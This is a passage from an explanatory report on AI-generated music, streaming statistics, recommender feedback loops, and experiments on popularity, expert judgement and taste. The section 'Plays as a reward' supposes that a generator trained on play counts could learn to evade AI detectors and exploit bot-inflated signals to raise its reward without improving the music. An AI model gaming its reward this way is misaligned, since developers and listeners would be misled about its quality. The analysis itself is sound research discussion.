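### How the two loops connect

The generator's loop and the recommender system's loop share an audience, and works can pass from one to the other:

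- Generator's loop: generator → new works → users' picks → next generator
- Recommender system's loop: recommender system → what people hear or see → plays and clicks → next recommender system
- From generator to recommender system: users' picks → works that users publish → recommender system
- From recommender system to generator: plays and clicks → popular works → training data → next generator

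A music generator that tends to produce ballads would put more ballads on streaming services. If a recommender system promoted them, listeners might grow fonder of ballads and pick more of them in the generator's app. The strength of the evidence varies a lot between these steps.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Users' picks help to train the next generator | In use: Suno says that it does this |
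| Users' picks enter public datasets | In use: JourneyDB contains Midjourney users' selections |
| A generator narrows further with each generation | Models and small experiments only |
| Recommendations change what people play | Holtz and colleagues' randomized experiment on podcasts |
| Plays and clicks train the next recommender system | In routine use |
| Repeated retraining makes users' choices more alike | Simulations only, with results that depend on the algorithm |
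| Exposure changes what people like | Porcaro and colleagues' 12-week study, which is suggestive |
| Streaming plays train a music generator | No company has said that it does this |

Nobody has observed the full feedback loop in music. Some streaming services weaken it by excluding AI-generated music from recommendations, but a developer could still complete it by training the next generator to imitate popular recordings.

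The two loops also run at different speeds. Spotify was already retraining its song embeddings every day when Anderson and colleagues studied it, so a recommender system can go through ten rounds in less than two weeks. Suno released v5.5 and v6 about six months apart. At that pace, the ten rounds that take ballads from 50% to 89% in the worked example would last about five years. Suno would have plenty of time to notice the change and add reference data.

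## What streaming records show about AI music

Most people who vote on Suno's songs are choosing between versions of a song based on their own idea. Some then upload the results to streaming services, where strangers can play them. Play counts are therefore a rough check on whether generators tuned on preferences make music that a wider audience wants. On three services with published figures, AI-generated tracks make up between a third and a half of new uploads but no more than 3% of listening. The reason for the low share of listening is unclear, because most of these tracks get little promotion and some services won't recommend them.

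### Play counts on Spotify

*An Empirical Analysis of AI Slop in Music Streaming* (Wu, Passananti and colleagues, 2026) reports that 92.7% of AI-generated tracks on Spotify drew negligible plays between January and May 2026. The University of Chicago researchers used metadata on nearly the whole catalogue that the activist group Anna's Archive had scraped and published. Their own additions brought the dataset to 185.6 million distinct tracks. About 53 million of these came out from January 2024 onwards, the period in which Suno and its rival Udio became widely available.

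The researchers had no recordings to test, so they looked up each newer track on Deezer, a French streaming service that labels AI music. They found 40.7 million of those tracks. Most of the missing ones came from countries where Deezer isn't available, such as India and Russia.

Deezer's detector identifies AI songs by traces that generators leave in the audio. In the researchers' test on songs from Suno, Udio and human musicians, a public version classified 99.6% of songs correctly. But when the researchers uploaded 20 Suno songs to Deezer after compressing them, shifting their pitch, adding reverb or passing them through another network, Deezer labelled none of them as AI. Deezer told the researchers it had seen little evidence of uploaders trying this. The detector is designed for fully generated songs, so it would normally count a song that a musician wrote with some help from AI as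 human-made.

| Plays | AI-generated tracks | Human-made tracks |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | 92.7% | 67.5% |
| At least 1,000 from January to May 2026 | 4.7% | 10.5% |
| At least 100,000 | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| At least 10 million | 0.0002% | 0.02% |

Spotify shows a track's play count only once it reaches 1,000, so "negligible" means fewer than 1,000 plays. The paper describes the top row as covering the five months alone, but in that case the second row would have to be 7.3% and 32.5%. The rows are consistent if the top one counts tracks whose total since release was still below 1,000.

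AI tracks went from under 1% of weekly releases in January 2024 to over 40% in November 2025, so a typical AI track was newer and had had less time to build up plays. Counting only plays gained in the five months, a human-made track was a little over twice as likely as an AI track to reach 1,000 plays, ten times as likely to reach 100,000, and about a hundred times as likely to reach 10 million.

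Low stream counts are also normal for recorded music in general. Nialler9's *Why 88% of Spotify songs didn’t make any revenue last year* cites figures from the data company Luminate showing that 88% of all available tracks had fewer than 1,000 streams in 2025.

Wu and colleagues estimate that AI music received about 0.3% of Spotify's royalties in each of the five months, or $13.4 million in total. Spotify doesn't publish royalties for individual tracks, so they assumed that every play was worth the same and applied AI's share to the average monthly payout in 2025. Only 1,632 AI tracks, roughly one in 5,000, earned more than $1,000.

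The 0.3% share is low partly because the same pool also pays for decades of older songs. AI does better among new releases. In the latest month the researchers examined, AI musicians released about 8,500 tracks that drew at least 6,000 plays a month, compared with an average of 72,000 such tracks a month from human musicians in late 2025. AI tracks were about a tenth of new songs at this modest level of success.

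A small group of uploaders also lowers the average. Only 2.7% of AI musicians release 30 or more tracks a month, but by October 2025 they were releasing more tracks than all the others combined. Their tracks became hits less than a third as often as the others' did. Making and distributing a song can cost as little as two cents, so these uploaders have no reason to discard the bad ones. The 92.7% figure is partly a result of people releasing nearly everything they generate.

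Listeners may also be less loyal to AI musicians. After a human musician's first big hit, their later tracks typically drew 16 times as many daily plays as their earlier ones, compared with 5 times as many for AI musicians. Some of the difference could come from concerts and interviews, which an invented singer can't easily give.

### Uploads and fraud on Deezer

Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (July 2026) reports about 90,000 AI uploads a day, more than half of all new music on peak days in June. The share was roughly 10% in January 2025, according to The Next Web's *Over half the music uploaded to Deezer is now AI* (2026). Human musicians haven't cut back. By Music Business Worldwide's calculation in *The AI Music Streaming Flood*, they uploaded about 90,000 tracks a day in January 2025 and 95,000 in April 2026.

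Apple Music has a similar imbalance between uploads and listening, according to figures from one of its executives, which giacomo.mov repeats in *AI Music Is 33% of Uploads but 0.5% of Plays*.

| Service | AI share of new uploads | AI share of listening or royalties |
|---|---|---|
| Spotify | Over 40% (November 2025) | About 0.3% of royalties (January–May 2026) |
| Deezer | Over 50% on peak days (June 2026) | 1–3% of streams |
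| Apple Music | Over 33% (May 2026) | Under 0.5% of listening time |

Fraud makes AI music's share of listening on Deezer look high. Deezer found that up to 85% of streams on AI tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, compared with 8% across its catalogue. If the 85% rate still applied in 2026, genuine plays of AI music would be 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams, close to the figures for the other two services.

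Deezer recommends none of the AI tracks it detects. Spotify had a spam filter in early 2026 but no general ban, yet AI music seems to have done about as badly there as on Deezer. This is weak evidence that a lack of recommendations isn't the main reason AI music does badly. The comparison is rough because the services have different audiences and the Spotify estimate may still include some bot plays.

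### The most-played AI acts

A few AI acts have been played many millions of times. Paste Magazine's *10 biggest AI music artists have made $6.1 million* (2026) reports estimates by Kapwing, a company that sells AI-powered editing software. Kapwing credits the top ten acts on Spotify with 595 million streams and $2.38 million in earnings, and the top ten on YouTube with 1.75 billion views and $3.7 million. One of the Spotify acts, a 1950s-style blues singer called Enlly Blue, has more than 95 million streams and estimated earnings of $380,000.

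Both Spotify figures work out to 0.4 cents a stream, so Kapwing seems to have multiplied play counts by a fixed rate. If bots produced some of the plays, the estimates would include money that nobody received.

It's also unclear how much of this is AI music. More than half of the YouTube total belongs to Cherry 葵 Nightcore, whose creator says she makes remixes with traditional production equipment. Another act, BOI WHAT, puts AI-generated SpongeBob vocals over a human artist's metalcore recordings. The list is decent evidence that songs involving AI can become popular, but weaker evidence of what a generator can do alone. It also isn't a fair sample, since Wu and colleagues counted more than 370,000 AI musicians on Spotify.

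### Policies that change the numbers

Deezer has excluded AI tracks from its algorithmic recommendations and editorial playlists since 2025, and has labelled them for listeners since June 2025. Deezer says the exclusion is why AI music gets so few of its streams. In July 2026 it announced that it would also delete AI tracks used for fraud and those that nobody had streamed for six months. Deleting unplayed tracks will make AI music look more popular, because the average number of plays per track will rise even if people listen to the same music as before. If a service deletes 60 unplayed tracks out of 100, for example, that average rises to 2.5 times its previous level.

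As one of several policy changes, Spotify announced in *Fighting Impersonation, Spam, and Deception* that a filter due in autumn 2025 would stop recommending tracks from uploaders who used spam tactics. The filter could have reduced some of the play counts that Wu and colleagues collected in early 2026.

In August 2026 Spotify announced an "AI Persona" badge for profiles whose public identity appears to be AI-generated. The badges first appeared in mid-September, too late to affect the Chicago figures. By default, Spotify leaves these profiles out of editorial and algorithmic recommendations, although people who follow one may still get its songs. Artists can declare themselves AI Personas, and Spotify's reviewers add the badge to others, starting with profiles above a certain audience size. Thousands of profiles had one by October, according to Stereogum's *Spotify Rolls Out AI Persona Badges,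 Removes 75 Million “Spammy Tracks”* (2026).

The badge depends on the name and pictures on a profile, and Spotify says it isn't about how the music was made. A researcher who used the badges to identify AI music would miss a real person who uploads Suno songs under their own name and face, and could wrongly count an invented singer whose songs were written by humans.

In October 2026, Spotify announced that it had stopped recommending more than 50 million tracks during the year, without necessarily deleting them, according to EconoTimes' *Spotify Excludes More Than 50 Million Tracks From Recommendations* (2026). Spotify also gave a separate figure of more than 75 million tracks deleted for serious or repeated rule violations, over a period it didn't specify.

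Spotify had already given the second number for the twelve months to September 2025, as reported in Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify has deleted 75m+ ‘spammy tracks’*. One of its directors repeated it the following July, according to TechCentral.ie's *Spotify removes 75m AI ‘slop’ tracks from its platform* (2026). So the October figure isn't evidence of another 75 million deletions.

These 50 million tracks may not all have been made with AI. Schlinger (2026), in *Spotify verbannt im laufenden Jahr 50 Millionen KI-Tracks aus Empfehlungen*, calls them "KI-Tracks" (AI tracks), but Spotify's own term is "slop or spam", which also covers duplicates and artificially short tracks. Wu and colleagues found that AI music made up 5.1% of the catalogue, or about 9.5 million tracks. Even with a year of rapid growth, AI is unlikely to account for all 50 million.

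### Whether exclusion reflects listeners' taste

One objection to these policies is that they protect human musicians from competition and have little to do with what listeners want. The companies' explanations partly support this. Deezer says excluding AI tracks helps stop them from diluting the royalty pool, and Spotify says its programming favours "authentic artists building careers in music". If these policies keep a song from reaching listeners, it can't win them over, however good it is.

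Spotify says listeners had already rejected the tracks it filtered. In *Spotify Removes 75 Million Songs Identified as 'AI-Generated Slop or Spam'*, Paul (2026) quotes the company as saying that it examined the tracks people were skipping, ignoring or asking not to hear, and that these were "consistently ones identified as slop or spam". A skip is better evidence of dislike than a low play count, because a listener who skips a track has heard at least the opening.

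The reply would be more convincing with numbers. Even if most heavily skipped tracks are slop, it doesn't follow that listeners skip most slop, let alone most AI music. The finding may also be partly circular, since listener engagement is one of the signals Spotify uses to identify slop.

The reply doesn't apply to AI Personas either, because Spotify excludes them for their identity, whatever their skip rate. Spotify argues that listeners have said they dislike discovering that a seemingly human artist is AI-generated. That preference is real, but a badge alone would deal with the deception. The preference doesn't explain why Spotify should also withhold the songs from people who might not mind.

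Surveys suggest some of the dislike is genuine. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) describes a Luminate survey in which interest in AI music fell between May and November, as some people's views shifted from positive to negative. About a third were indifferent. But people who dislike the idea of AI music may still enjoy a particular song, especially if they can't tell that AI made it.

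Even without any exclusion, low plays would be a poor measure of taste. A Suno user can upload a song in an afternoon without telling anyone, and because tens of thousands of others arrive the same day, it may never be played. A streaming service could learn much more by recommending AI and human-made songs by equally unknown artists to randomly chosen listeners, labeling the songs for half of those listeners, and comparing how often people skipped or saved them.

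To find out whether preference training helped, researchers would need to compare plays for songs from versions of a generator with more and less of it. Deezer says its detector can identify which model made a track, so the company might be able to compare successive versions of Suno. Deezer excludes songs from all these versions from its recommendations, so recommendations wouldn't give any version an advantage. But newer versions would differ in more than their preference training.

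### Plays as a reward

Fraud would be a serious problem for a developer who used play counts to train a generator. Suppose a lullaby has 900 plays, all from people, and a 35-second synthesizer loop has 200 plays from people and 5,000 from bots. A preference pair based on total plays would favour the loop.

Such errors wouldn't cancel out over many pairs, because the people running the bots choose which tracks to play. One tactic that Spotify's filter targets is uploading tracks just over 30 seconds long, so a reward model could learn that short tracks are popular, and the generator would then make more of them. Deezer removes the fraudulent streams it detects before paying royalties and could also remove them before training, but an outside developer who saw only the public totals couldn't filter them out.

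Excluding detected AI songs from recommendations could also distort the reward. Songs that escape the detector remain eligible and so tend to collect more plays. A generator trained on those plays could learn to leave fewer of the traces that detectors look for, which would raise its reward without improving the music. Wu and colleagues' test suggests that a small change would be enough, since a little reverb let songs escape detection.

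### What play counts leave out about variety

Plays and royalties don't measure whether songs sound alike. Wu and colleagues report that the 1% of AI musicians who covered the most genres had each released music in more than 12, and some in as many as 57. The researchers see this as a spam strategy of trying many genres in the hope of a hit. A count of genres could therefore make AI music look varied even if the songs within each genre were nearly identical.

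Wu and colleagues' map of Spotify's recommendations offers weak evidence that AI tracks resemble one another. AI tracks made up only 1.2% of the map's 33 million tracks, but they received nearly 40% of the recommendations that led from other AI tracks. Even after accounting for genre similarity, the odds that a recommendation led to an AI track were about 95 times as high if it started from an AI track. Wu and colleagues suggest that AI tracks share characteristics because most come from a few generators. But Spotify's system also learns from listening habits, so the same pattern could appear if a small group of fans, or bots, played a lot of AI music.

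*Data-Driven Analysis of Text-Conditioned AI-Generated Music* (2025) looks for patterns in the text that accompanies songs from Suno and Udio. That text can't establish how similar the recordings sound. To measure acoustic variety, researchers could compute embeddings from the audio of AI and human-made songs of the same genre and release month, then compare the average distance between songs within each group.

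Researchers measuring whether AI makes music more uniform would have to decide whether to count each song once or once per play. With AI at 40% of releases, two new songs picked at random are both AI-generated 16% of the time. With AI at 0.3% of plays, two plays picked at random are both of AI songs in about one of every 110,000 pairs. If every AI song sounded the same, the catalogue would become much more uniform, but most people's listening would hardly change.

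If a developer collected all new releases from late 2025 as reference data, about 40% of the tracks would be AI-generated. Keeping only tracks with at least 100,000 plays would reduce that share to roughly 6%, based on the rates in Wu and colleagues' data. But it would also discard almost all of the obscure human music that could have kept the next model's output varied.

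## Experiments on whether popularity tracks quality

Spotify play counts reflect promotion, timing and luck as well as listeners' taste, and nobody can rerun a year to see whether the same songs would become popular again. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) approximated such a rerun on a small scale. Eight separate audiences chose from the same 48 songs on the researchers' website, the Music Lab, and the resulting charts differed considerably.

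### One set of songs, eight charts

Most of the 14,341 participants came from a website for teenagers, and the songs were by bands they hadn't heard of. A participant picked songs from a list, rated each one from one to five stars while it played, and could then download it. One group saw only the names of the bands and songs. Everyone else also saw how many times earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers divided these people at random among eight "worlds", each with its own download counts starting at zero.

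Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its share of downloads in the group that saw no download counts. No critic judged the songs, so the experiment tests whether popularity tracks how much these listeners liked a song when they chose alone, which may not be the same as merit.

Popularity and quality were only loosely related. In every world, downloads were more concentrated on a few songs than in the group that saw no download counts. Song popularity also varied more between worlds than between random halves of that group. Songs that the group favored did better on average in the worlds, and its top choices seldom did badly, but a song in the middle could finish almost anywhere. Watts later wrote in the New York Times that "Lockdown", by the band 52metro, ranked 26th of 48 in the group that saw no counts, but first in one world and 40th in another. A song in that group's top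 five had only an even chance of reaching the top five in a given world.

The researchers ran the experiment twice. The first time, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. The second time, participants who could see the download counts got a single column with the most downloaded song at the top, and success became more unequal and less predictable. Salganik and colleagues attribute this to a stronger signal about other people's choices, but position bias probably contributed too.

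The ranking of stories by upvotes on r/WritingPrompts is like the chart from a single world in the experiment, and a rerun could have produced a different winner. A Suno user choosing between two new songs is more like a participant in the group that saw no counts, because nobody else has voted on those songs. On this evidence, private paired votes are a better record of what people like than public totals.

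### When the chart is false

In 2008 Salganik and Watts published a follow-up with 12,207 participants. They let the songs collect downloads, then reversed the counts, so that the most downloaded song appeared with the lowest count and the least downloaded with the highest. Later participants saw these false counts, and their own downloads added to them.

For most songs, the false popularity became partly real, but the very best songs recovered in the long run. People also downloaded fewer songs overall when the chart was false, so the false chart seems to have led some of them to music they didn't want.

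*Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* describes how such a recovery can happen. Some people resist the crowd and choose the better option, and their choices give people who choose later a reason to do the same.

Suppose 70% of people deciding alone would choose song A over song B, but a false chart puts B ahead. If 20% of listeners always choose the leader and the rest decide for themselves, A gets 56% of new downloads (0.8 × 0.7) and eventually overtakes B. If 40% choose the leader, A gets only 42% and B stays ahead. When private opinion is split 51 to 49 in A's favour, B can stay ahead even if only 3% of listeners follow the chart. A clear favourite can therefore recover from a bad start, but early luck tends to decide the order of songs with nearly equal appeal.

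### Liking what is familiar

People's private preferences can depend on what they have seen or heard before. James Cutting, a psychologist at Cornell University, tested this in 2003 with 66 pairs of Impressionist paintings. The paintings in each pair were by the same artist and had similar dates and subjects. He counted how often each painting appeared in books in Cornell's libraries. Among the pairs shown in colour, students preferred the painting that was printed more often 57% of the time, although they recognized fewer than 3% of the pictures. Children aged six to nine showed no such preference.

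Adults might prefer the more printed paintings because publishers choose better paintings and adults can recognize them. To test this, Cutting changed what another class saw. Over 21 lectures, he showed the less printed painting from each pair four times and the more printed one once, for about two seconds each time and without comment. These students later preferred the more printed painting only 48% of the time. Quality can't explain the drop from 57%, because the paintings were the same.

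Cutting concluded that repeated exposure helps keep famous paintings famous. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experimental Philosophy of Art and Aesthetics* (2024) explains, a sceptic of the idea that good art passes the test of time can therefore reply that people like the surviving works because they have seen them more often.

But Cutting used only paintings by respected artists, so his results don't show that people would come to like bad ones. An experiment described in *How do you know if 'bad' art really is bad?* (Meskin, Moore and colleagues, 2013) tested this with landscapes by John Everett Millais, a well-regarded Victorian painter, and pictures by Thomas Kinkade, a commercially successful American whose work one reviewer called "a kitsch crime against aesthetics". More than 100 students took part, according to the University of Leeds' *Does increased exposure to a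 piece of art make us like it more?*. During classes, one group saw some of the paintings once and others four or five times, while a control group saw none. Both groups then rated all the paintings.

The students liked Kinkade's paintings less after seeing them more often. The university's announcement says they liked Millais's more, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this increase was not statistically significant. The experiment is therefore evidence that exposure doesn't always increase liking, but much weaker evidence that it makes people like good work more.

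Meskin and colleagues argue that repeated viewing helps people notice what is good or bad in a painting. Boredom could also explain the result, since people may tire quickly of a picture that is easy to take in. And with only one painter on each side, any difference between Kinkade and Millais could be responsible. A critic might reply, though, that a painting with nothing left to find on the fifth viewing is worse for that reason.

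The researchers also propose, as a rough test, that a work is bad if people like it less the more they see it. For a follow-up study, they considered using paintings by Armen Eloyan, whose work critics had described as deliberately bad, but dropped him after coming to like the paintings. If researchers reclassify every bad painting that people come to like, the test can't fail. The Kinkade experiment is less open to this objection because it relied on the critics' existing opinion of him.

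The philosopher Bence Nanay objects that these experiments measure quick reactions, whereas aesthetic judgement usually involves reflection over time. Most votes used in preference training are also quick reactions, so they can't show which songs listeners tire of fastest. A developer could find out by asking users to compare the same two songs again after ten plays. Pairs on which many people changed their minds would show where first votes differ from later judgements.

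### Readers who preferred AI poems

Quick judgements can also favour work that is easy to understand. Porter and Machery (2024), in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*, showed people without expertise in poetry a mix of poems by famous poets and by an early version of ChatGPT. The readers identified the source correctly 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. They were more likely to think a person had written a poem when it was by ChatGPT than when it was by a famous poet.

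In a second experiment, 696 people rated poems on 14 qualities, such as beauty, rhythm and originality. According to Nature Asia, people who were told the poems were by AI rated them lower on 13 of the qualities than people who were told a person wrote them, whether or not that was true. A third group, not told who wrote the poems, rated the AI poems more favourably than the human ones.

Believing that a poem came from AI lowered readers' ratings of it, but the AI poems still did better than the famous ones. The researchers' best guess, according to Smithsonian magazine, is that the AI poems did better because they were simpler and easier to follow. *Understanding how personality traits, experiences, and attitudes shape negative bias toward AI-generated artworks* reports a similar result for pictures. Its participants couldn't reliably tell which images were AI-generated, but liked them more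 than the human-made ones selected for the study.

Davis (2024), in *ChatGPT’s Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*, thought much less of the poems. He and the readers may have been responding to the same features, since a poem that makes its point plainly is pleasant on one reading but can be dull to someone who has read hundreds like it.

Porter and Machery's experiment had no group of experts, so it can't show whether training in poetry changes the preference for the AI poems. It also doesn't separate the effect of AI authorship from the effect of simplicity. If researchers added plain, rhyming verse by unknown human poets and readers liked it just as much, the preference would be for easy poems in general.

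### Trained writers and general readers

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared the judgments of 28 writers from leading American graduate programmes in creative writing with those of 516 college-educated people recruited through a site for research volunteers. The trained writers also wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 prize-winning authors. When they judged human passages against AI versions, they were never given their own.

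Each writer received 20 excerpts from an author's work, a description of the author's style and a summary of what should happen in the passage they were to write. Three models that are now old, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, got the same instructions. For 30 living authors, the researchers also fine-tuned a copy of GPT-4o on each author's complete books, leaving out the excerpts the writing task was based on. Readers compared one human and one AI passage without knowing which was which, and chose the better written one or, in a separate task, the one closer to the author's style.

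| Readers | What they judged | Prompted AI: odds ratio | Prompted AI: chosen | Tuned AI: odds ratio | Tuned AI: chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | Quality | 0.13 | 27% | 1.87 | 58% |
| Trained writers | Style | 0.16 | 29% | 8.16 | 74% |
| General readers | Quality | 1.82 | 57% | 5.42 | 70% |
| General readers | Style | 1.06 | 51% | 16.65 | 80% |

An odds ratio above 1 means readers chose the AI passage more often. The ratios make the preferences look stronger than they are because they divide the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one. If readers choose the AI passage 74% of the time, its odds are about 2.85 to 1 and the human passage's are about 0.35 to 1, so the odds ratio is roughly 8. The paper reports the percentages for the tuned models, and those for the prompted models can be calculated from their odds ratios.

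Before tuning, trained writers judging quality chose the AI passage about a quarter of the time, while general readers chose it more than half the time. A reward model trained on the general readers' votes would have learned to favour prose that the trained writers thought was worse. This is the clearest evidence in these experiments that popularity and expert judgement can differ.

After tuning, the trained writers' preference reversed, and general readers favoured the AI by a wider margin. The two conditions used partly different authors and models, but the pattern also holds for most individual authors. For 24 of the 30 authors, readers chose the AI passage for quality more often after tuning, with a median gain of 13 percentage points.

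The tuning only taught each model to imitate one author's books, without using any votes. The results satisfied a majority of trained writers, so they had probably disliked the models' default style more than any lack of ability. Post-training helps to form that style, but this experiment can't show how much of it comes from training on people's preferences.

It's less clear what the trained writers were reacting to. A commercial AI detector flagged 97% of the prompted passages as AI-written, but only 3% of the tuned ones. Among prompted passages, trained writers were less likely to choose those that the detector scored as more AI-like. The researchers estimate that clichés accounted for 16% of this relationship, and three measured features of style together for 25%. Unmeasured faults in the prose could explain the rest. The writers may also have recognized AI text and judged it more harshly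 for that reason, much as Porter and Machery's readers did when told that a poem was by AI.

The result is also narrower than the paper's title suggests. The human passages were imitations written by students and recent graduates for $75 each, so the tuned models didn't beat the prize-winning authors. Each tuned model had trained on an author's complete works, while the people had 20 excerpts. Each model contributed one short passage, so the comparison rests on 30 pieces of AI writing. A much larger but less controlled test, a New York Times quiz that Chakrabarty and colleagues cite, found a smaller preference, with 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferring the AI passages.

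### Identifying AI music

In November 2025, Deezer and the polling company Ipsos reported that 97% of 9,000 people in eight countries failed to identify which of three tracks were AI-generated. If passing meant being right about all three, a coin toss for each track would pass 12.5% of the time. A 3% pass rate would then be well below chance, which suggests that differences in how the tracks sounded led most people to the same wrong answer.

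Readers must also have noticed some difference between the two kinds of poem, because they mislabelled them more often than not. "Indistinguishable" is therefore not quite the right word for either result.

Accuracy also depends on which songs listeners hear. *Echoes of Humanity*, a 2025 experiment with songs from Suno, asked people to pick the AI song from a pair, and they were more accurate when the two songs were similar. With a folk ballad and a techno track, a listener has little to compare, so poor performance may be due more to the test than to the generator.

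Even if listeners could never tell AI songs from human ones, that would reveal little about quality, because a song that passes for human might pass for a mediocre human song. Nor does being detectable as AI make a song bad. Deezer's detector relies on traces that most listeners presumably never notice, so a song can be easy for software to detect and still be enjoyable. Similarly, general readers preferred the prompted models' prose even though software recognized nearly all of it as AI-generated.

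### Paintings and a song made from survey answers

In 1993, more than two decades before anyone trained a generator on votes, the artists Vitaly Komar and Alexander Melamid tried to make popular work directly from poll answers. They commissioned a telephone poll of 1,001 Americans about what they liked in a picture. People favoured blue, landscapes and outdoor scenes, so the artists painted *America's Most Wanted*, a lakeside view with deer, some people out for a walk and George Washington. They also painted *America's Least Wanted*, a small abstract picture of sharp-edged shapes.

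They later did the same with music, working with the composer Dave Soldier and the lyricist Nina Mankin. *The Most Wanted Song* is a love duet of about five minutes at a moderate tempo. *The Most Unwanted Song* lasts more than 20 minutes and includes bagpipes, an accordion, a children's choir and an operatic soprano rapping about cowboys. In his notes, Soldier predicted that 72% of listeners, give or take 12 points, would like the wanted song and that fewer than 200 people in the world would enjoy the unwanted one.

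Komar and Melamid's projects were satire and included no controlled test of how many people liked the results, so they can't prove that popular taste is bad. A better painter might have made a beautiful picture of a lake and some deer. The pair also polled people in other countries and again painted mostly blue landscapes, but some of the similarity must come from the same two artists interpreting every poll.

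The works do illustrate a real problem with averaging answers about separate features. Suppose three listeners have opinions about three instruments:

| Listener | Saxophone | Strings | Synthesizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Likes | Likes | Hates |
| 2 | Hates | Likes | Likes |
| 3 | Likes | Hates | Likes |

Each instrument wins by two votes to one, but every listener hates one of the three. A survey of features would favor a song with all three instruments, but listeners would probably reject that song in a vote on finished songs.

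Preference training normally uses votes on finished works, so a generator tuned this way needn't make the same mistake. A developer would come closest to it by training separate reward models for melody, lyrics and sound and adding up their scores. A song could then score well on all three even if its parts didn't fit together, and only a vote on the whole song would reveal that.

### Whether expert agreement shows merit

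If popularity is an unreliable guide, a developer could ask experts instead. In the prose experiment, trained writers agreed with one another far more than general readers did. On the quality of prompted passages, agreement was 0.41 among trained writers and 0.08 among general readers, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two trained writers would choose the same passage about 77% of the time. Two general readers would do so about 55% of the time, slightly below the 60% agreement in the MusicRL experiment.

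Low agreement doesn't make public votes useless, because pooling them reduces the noise. By a standard formula for combined ratings (the Spearman-Brown formula), the reliability of k judges is

k × a ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × a)

where a is the agreement between individual judges. Three trained writers judged each pair, which gives a reliability of about 0.68. Nineteen general readers judged each prompted pair, which gives 0.62. A developer can thus get a nearly as consistent verdict from the public by collecting more votes, but it will be a different verdict. Consistency alone can't show which group is right.

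A sceptic would say that the trained writers agree because they went through similar programmes. Teachers and classmates taught them to cut clichés and leave things unsaid, and they read many of the same admired authors, so their agreement would reflect a house style. Cutting's results strengthen this objection, since people who study a canon also see more of it than anybody else. The writers also had a professional interest in the result, because cheap AI prose threatens their future income.

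The reversal after tuning is good evidence against the cruder version of this objection, that the trained writers were defending human writers whatever the text was like. They didn't know which passages were by AI, and they chose the tuned model's work over that of their own peers. But shared training could still explain the result, because the tuned models imitated the kind of author that people in such programmes admire.

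Shared training isn't always a reason to distrust agreement. Radiologists agree because they trained together, and their training taught them to see tumours that other people miss. The comparison is difficult because a biopsy can confirm a tumour. A researcher can confirm that a passage is full of clichés, but has no comparable test to show that the clichés make it bad.

Two partial checks are possible. Experts from separate traditions, such as Nigerian novelists and Korean editors, could judge the same passages in good translations. If they agreed, it would be harder to attribute their agreement to a shared education. Researchers could also teach close reading to a random half of a group of general readers, using texts unrelated to the test, and see whether their choices moved towards the experts'. A shift would show that the training had changed their taste, though a sceptic could still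 call it indoctrination.

A stronger test would leave out the teaching. General readers would reread the passages over some weeks without hearing anyone's opinion, then choose again. If their choices moved towards those the trained writers had made on a first reading, that would suggest the writers had noticed sooner what general readers see only after rereading, as David Hume expected of good critics. The Kinkade experiment offers a little evidence of this kind, because students who got no instruction moved towards the critics' opinion of his paintings. Nobody has yet run an equivalent experiment with AI-generated stories or songs.

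## Whether quality differs in kind from popularity

When trained writers and general readers prefer different passages in a blind test, a developer can't decide which group to train on by collecting more votes. The choice depends on what quality is, which philosophers have long disputed. The question is confusing partly because a critic who says a number-one song isn't any good could mean several things.

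A critic who calls a hit song bad might think that promotion or luck made the chart a poor record of what listeners enjoyed. The critic might instead think that listeners did enjoy the song but are poor judges of music. A more radical critic would say that a song's quality isn't an amount of enjoyment, no matter who enjoys it. Asking what would change the critic's mind helps show which of these they mean.

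| Complaint | What would show that the song is good after all | What a developer should change |
|---|---|---|
| Popularity is a noisy measure | A larger and fairer vote by the same audience | Collect more and better data |
| The wrong people are voting | A vote by better judges | Choose different judges |
| Quality isn't a quantity of responses | No vote of any kind | Stop maximizing a single score |

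Evidence for one complaint about popularity metrics may not support the others. The Music Lab's eight charts showed that popularity is noisy, but they couldn't show that the participants had bad taste.

### Hume's qualified judges

In *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), the Scottish philosopher David Hume agreed that beauty belongs to people's feelings, but pointed out that nobody believes the proverb that it is pointless to dispute about tastes when two works differ enough in quality. The reasoning behind the proverb is that a feeling is not a claim about the world, so people can feel differently about a poem without any of them being mistaken. Yet anyone who ranked John Ogilby, a minor poet and translator, alongside John Milton would seem as absurd as someone who thought a pond was as big as the ocean.

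Hume's solution was to count only the feelings of true judges, who have good sense, a delicate taste, practice in the art, experience of comparing many works, and freedom from prejudice. Such people are rare, and he called their joint verdict "the true standard of taste and beauty".

Hume explained delicacy with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste a barrel of wine. Both call it good, but one notices a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. Everybody laughs at them until someone empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather thong. The key proves that the men noticed something others had missed, but not that leather spoils wine. To persuade someone who doubts that a poem has a fault, Hume's critic appeals to the doubter's own taste, by finding other poems in which the doubter already dislikes the same thing and then showing that this poem has it too.

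Practice matters because first impressions mislead. Hume described "a flutter or hurry of thought" on first reading, and a showy kind of beauty that pleases at first but soon grows tiresome. People cast most preference votes during this first encounter with a work.

Hume's standard is still an aggregate of responses. If r is how much each person enjoys a work, and w is how much that person's enjoyment counts, his standard and a popularity chart both have the form

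quality of a work = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃ + …

A chart gives everyone the same weight, whereas Hume in effect gave most people a weight of zero. Among those who remain, he treated pleasure as the final test of quality. He criticized the Italian poet Ariosto for improbable plots and constant interruptions, but added that if readers' pleasure really came from such features, "they cannot be faults".

The test of time should also filter out the effects of fashion and powerful patrons, which can make a bad poet popular for a while but differ between ages and countries. Homer, for example, pleased readers in ancient Athens and Rome, and still pleased them in the Paris and London of Hume's day. The test is less reliable if fame keeps itself going, as Cutting's experiment with paintings suggests it can.

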